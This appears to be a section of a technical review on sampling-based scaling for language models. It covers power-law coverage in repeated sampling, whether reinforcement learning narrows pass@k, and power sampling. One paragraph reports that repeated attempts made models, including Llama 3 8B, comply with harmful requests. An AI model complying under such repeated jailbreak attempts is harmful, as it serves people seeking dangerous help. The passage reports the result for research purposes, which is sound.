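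Extra draws helped little without a reliable verifier. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, going from 100 to 10,000 draws raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent. Brown and colleagues tried to select the correct answers by majority vote, with a reward model, and with a combination of the two. Over the same increase in draws, the best improvement any of these methods made in the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent.

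### Why the average follows a power law

If each draw solves a problem with probability p, the chance that k draws all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. But Brown and colleagues found that the failure rate averaged over many problems falls much more slowly, roughly as a power of k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute this slower decline to how p varies between problems.

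Suppose that near zero the density of p over problems is c · p^(b−1), for some constants c and b. For large k, only problems with a small p still matter, and for them (1 − p)^k is close to exp(−pk). The average failure rate is then

∫ exp(−pk) · c · p^(b−1) dp = c · Γ(b) / k^b

where Γ is the gamma function. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in k requires this kind of density near zero.

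After k draws, most of the unsolved problems are those with p below about 1/k. When the target is the base model restricted to correct answers, the share of such problems is the coverage profile at N = k, so the profile follows a power law with the same exponent:

Cov_N ≈ (c/b) / N^b

The exponent b determines how much additional draws reduce the failure rate. If b is 0.3, ten times as many draws halve the failure rate, and reducing it from 10 per cent to 1 per cent takes about 2,000 times as many. If b is 1 or less and the power law holds down to p = 0, the average of 1/p is infinite, and so is response coverage, even though repeated sampling would eventually solve every problem.

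To test the explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues used Brown and colleagues' data for the Pythia models on 128 MATH problems, and data from attempts to make leading AI models comply with 159 harmful requests. On each problem or request, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts. The distributions of p were close to power laws near zero for every model except Llama 3 8B. That model complied with every request within the permitted number of attempts, so it had no group of very hard cases, and its average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

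A smooth curve up to k = 10,000 contains almost no information about problems with p far below 0.0001. Suppose 5 per cent of the problems in a test have p = 10^−7. With 10,000 draws, the results would look the same if their p were 10^−100. With 100 million draws, the model would solve nearly all of these problems if p were 10^−7 and none if p were 10^−100. Schaeffer and colleagues predict performance at larger k by fitting a smooth distribution to the measured values of p and the number of problems with no successes. On artificial data, this method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the error of the usual curve fit. For real problems, the shape of the distribution below the smallest measurable p remains an assumption.

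### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

Reinforcement learning improves a model's first answer, but it may do this only by raising the probability of answers the base model already gives. To test this, Yue and colleagues compared pass@k (the share of problems solved within k tries) before and after training, with k up to 1,024 on some tests. They covered mathematics, programming and questions about images, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew.

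In one run, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for 450 steps on 2,000 mathematics problems. On 821 test problems, pass@1 rose from 10.2 to 28.3 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 69.1 to 63.9 per cent, a loss of about 43 problems. Of the 30 problems from AIME 2024, a trained model solved 19, and its base model solved all of those and four more. They conclude that the base model limits what this kind of training can achieve. By contrast, a model distilled from a stronger one had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k, because it learned from the stronger model's answers.

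Training doesn't always cause a loss at large k, though. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms on the same test problems, and three of them produced models with a pass@256 slightly above the base model's. In the 450-step run, the loss grew as training went on.

Several replies dispute the conclusion. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) cites the developers of ProRL, who argue that prolonged reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) expands the range of problems a model can solve and keeps it ahead of the base model. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) selected problems that a base model had failed 256 times in a row. During ordinary training, some of them became solvable within 256 attempts, but the model increasingly lost the ability to solve other problems. The paper describes the gains as new capacity on problems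 that the base model cannot reach. This claim is too strong, because 256 failures are compatible with a success probability p of up to about 1 per cent per attempt.

In the same paper, updates based only on prompts where all eight sampled answers were wrong raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. On real problems, making common wrong answers less likely may leave more probability for correct ones, whereas wrong answers in the hidden-answer problem carry no information that helps find the correct one.

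*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* also reports higher pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models after training that included teacher guidance on problems near or beyond the limit of what they could solve. This is compatible with the claim in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) that training without outside exploration mainly reweights what the model already samples.

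### Which crossings are real

The curves for base and trained models can cross by chance. Neighbouring values of pass@k come from the same sampled answers, so if one value is too low, the next probably is too. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) therefore requires evidence that the trained model is ahead at some k and behind at a larger one, using a 95 per cent confidence band that covers the whole curve at once. Of nine public models tested at their usual limits on answer length, only one met this standard, and only narrowly. None met it after a correction for the number of tests. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine models.

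This is weak evidence against crossings, because such tests often miss small effects. For ProRL, a test with 1,000 problems and 256 answers per problem had a 21 per cent chance of detecting the estimated loss. Yang calculates that adding problems helps much more than adding answers per problem. For another model, DeepScaleR, a test with about a million answers spread over 4,000 problems would have an 88 per cent chance of detecting the loss at a strict significance level, compared with 49 per cent for 1,000 problems.

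The limit on answer length can also determine whether a crossing appears, since an answer that runs out of tokens counts as wrong. On one set of 1,000 problems, DeepScaleR showed no crossing with a limit of 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a statistically supported one at 32,000. At 8,000 tokens, 31 per cent of the base model's answers ran out of tokens, compared with 12 per cent of the trained model's.

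Yang then collected 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training data and tested four models with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues measured two more on 120 AIME problems, with 512 answers per problem from each base and trained model. The table shows the difference between trained and base model in percentage points:

| Trained model | Difference at k = 1 | Difference at large k | Source |
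|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 450 steps | +18.1 | −5.2 (k = 256) | Yue and colleagues |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 (k = 128) | Yang |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 (k = 128) | Yang |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 (k = 128) | Yang |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 (k = 128) | Yang |
| Qwen3-4B | +9.5 | −0.2 (k = 256) | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | +8.6 | −1.5 (k = 256) | Zhang and colleagues |

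Yang's tests statistically support the crossings of the two 1.5B models, including ProRL, whose developers argue for the opposite result. The two 7B models show no statistically supported loss. Reinforcement learning therefore sometimes reduces the number of problems a model can solve in many tries, and it does not add many in any of these comparisons. The AIME results may also favour the base model slightly, because a model with more varied answers makes more lucky guesses. In 16 attempts at a problem, Qwen3-4B gave an average of 9.4 different final answers before training and 8.0 after.

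All these models are small by current standards. Outside researchers can't run the same comparison on the leading closed models, because their base versions are not public.

### Problems that training loses

With a pass-or-fail reward, tilting multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β) on every problem. If training produced the tilted distribution exactly, pass@k would therefore rise at every k, and the curves would never cross. A loss at large k must come from real training departing from that distribution.

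Yang finds that the losses come from a small group of problems. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. When the trained model could still solve one of the hardest problems that the base model had solved, that problem had usually become several times easier for it. But the trained model never solved 2 to 3 per cent of the problems the base model had solved, and these account for the whole deficit at large k. On these problems, it nearly always finished its answer but kept reaching the same wrong result. Even when Yang supplied up to 4,096 tokens of correct reasoning from the base model, the trained model still failed to solve most of these problems.

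Yang suggests that training both rewards correct answers and sharpens the model's distribution. Sharpening raises every answer's probability to a power α above 1, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives the one correct answer with probability 0.1, and the remaining 0.9 is spread evenly over 90 wrong answers. With α = 4, sharpening raises the correct answer's probability to about 0.99. But if one wrong answer has probability 0.3 and 60 others evenly share the remaining 0.6, the same sharpening lowers it to about 0.01. The correct answer's initial probability p is 0.1 in both cases, so p alone doesn't determine whether sharpening helps or hurts.

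In a controlled comparison, Yang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in several ways and drew 4,096 answers to each of 3,000 new problems. All four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at about k = 200 and stayed behind. A version trained on worked solutions stayed ahead at every k.

The trained model seems to have learned token choices that help on more problems than it can solve itself. Zhang and colleagues tested a hybrid in which the base model writes the answer but uses the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differ. This requires running both models for every token. The hybrid solved 67.5 per cent of the AIME problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4 per cent for the trained Qwen3-4B and 61.6 per cent for the base model. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, while its lead over the base model falls just short of significance.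 A random mixture of whole answers from the two models did no better than either model alone.

### Power sampling

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sharpen a base model's distribution without any training. They call the target the power distribution:

π_α(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^α

They found that α = 4 worked best. The distribution proportional to π_ref(y)^α is a tilted distribution with reward log π_ref(y) and β = 1/(α − 1), which is 1/3 here. It needs no verifier because the base model's own probability serves as a sign of quality.

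Sampling each token at a low temperature also sharpens the distribution, but without accounting for later tokens. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a model that starts by planning 40 per cent of the time and guessing the other 60 per cent. It is right 95 per cent of the time after planning and 55 per cent after guessing, or 71 per cent overall. With α = 4, sharpening each token separately makes the model guess more often and raises its accuracy to only 74 per cent. Sharpening the distribution over whole answers raises accuracy to 86 per cent, because it favours the single most likely answer, which starts with planning.

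Karan and Du sample from the power distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings method. The algorithm writes an answer in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, it picks a random position in the text so far, rewrites everything from there on at a low temperature, and accepts or rejects the new version using the Metropolis–Hastings rule. It does this ten times before starting the next block. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, this takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

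Karan and Du acknowledge that such a chain can need exponentially many steps to reach its target. For example, suppose the base model chooses the first d bits uniformly at random. One special opening has a single possible continuation, and every other opening is followed by d more random bits. The answer with the special opening is 2^d times as likely as any other under the base model, and 16^d times as likely under the power distribution with α = 4. Since there are fewer than 4^d other answers, the special answer has almost all of the target's probability. But every opening is equally likely under the base model, so these probabilities don't help the chain find the special one. By the hidden-answer argument, the chain needs about 2^d proposals to find it.

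In the experiments, accuracy stopped improving after about ten steps per block. This could mean that the chain had converged or got stuck.

Ji and colleagues replace the chain with a next-token rule. Each token's weight is its base probability to the power α times a factor that depends on the possible continuations. This factor is the average of π_ref(continuation)^(α−1) over completions by the base model, so it plays the same role as the value function. They estimate it from eight completions for each of eight candidate tokens, looking ahead one block at a time. This was up to about ten times as fast as the chain. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

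| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling, Markov chain | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Power sampling, next-token rule | 75.8% | 60.4% | 40.9% |
| GRPO, trained on MATH | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Low temperature alone accounts for about three-quarters of the chain's gain on MATH500. GRPO training used only mathematics, so the other two columns show how well its gains transfer. Karan and Du's largest lead over GRPO, 59.8 points on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, is partly due to GRPO having reduced that model's accuracy from 21.3 to 13.4 per cent.

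Other methods speed up the sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) uses sequential Monte Carlo. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the rewriting on places where the model is uncertain, and reports running up to 12.6 times as fast as the original chain. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) also rewrites from decision points.

Power sampling seems to help mainly on problems that the base model already covers well. In Karan and Du's experiments on MATH500, power sampling had a higher pass@k than the base model at small k and the same pass@k at large k. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with Qwen3-4B. On MATH500, power sampling raised pass@1 from 71.1 to 73.5 per cent, but in eight attempts it solved 400 of the 500 problems, while ordinary sampling solved 408. Power sampling solved two problems that ordinary sampling missed, and missed ten that ordinary sampling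 solved.

Power sampling gave no consistent gain on AIME problems, where correct answers are rarer. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B scored 16.7 per cent with power sampling and 20.0 per cent with ordinary sampling, while the version trained with reinforcement learning scored 26.7 per cent. Power sampling also roughly doubled the share of answers that ended in repetition, from 6.7 to 13.1 per cent. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so the power distribution can give it high probability even when it is useless. Zhang and colleagues used the original settings with a limit of 8,192 tokens, and a longer chain might do better.

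These results support the view that much of the gain from reinforcement learning on easier problems comes from sharpening. They don't show that sharpening can produce answers the base model hardly ever samples.

### Success against task length

These experiments all measure coverage on fixed sets of problems, while the theory of exponential decay describes how p changes as the same kind of task gets longer. In the earlier experiments that varied task length, a constant error rate per step usually fitted poorly. In Zhao's chains of small calculations, for example, Qwen3-8B's error rate over the first 24 steps works out at 0.57 per cent per step in 24-step tasks and 1.38 per cent in 48-step tasks.

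Averages over tasks of different difficulty can hide exponential decay, and the algebra behind the power law in k shows how slowly such an average can fall. Suppose each task has its own constant error rate e per step, and near zero the density of e over tasks is c · e^(b−1). The average success rate at H steps is then about

c · Γ(b) / H^b

which falls only as a power of H, although success on every single task falls exponentially.

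Separating changes in the error rate from differences between tasks would require running the same kind of task at many lengths, with thousands of attempts at each problem. At an error rate of 1.38 per cent per step, p would reach one in a thousand after about 500 steps, which 10,000 attempts could still measure. If log p fell linearly with length up to that point, it would be reasonable to extrapolate exponential decay. At 2,000 steps, p would then be about 10^−12, too small to check by sampling.
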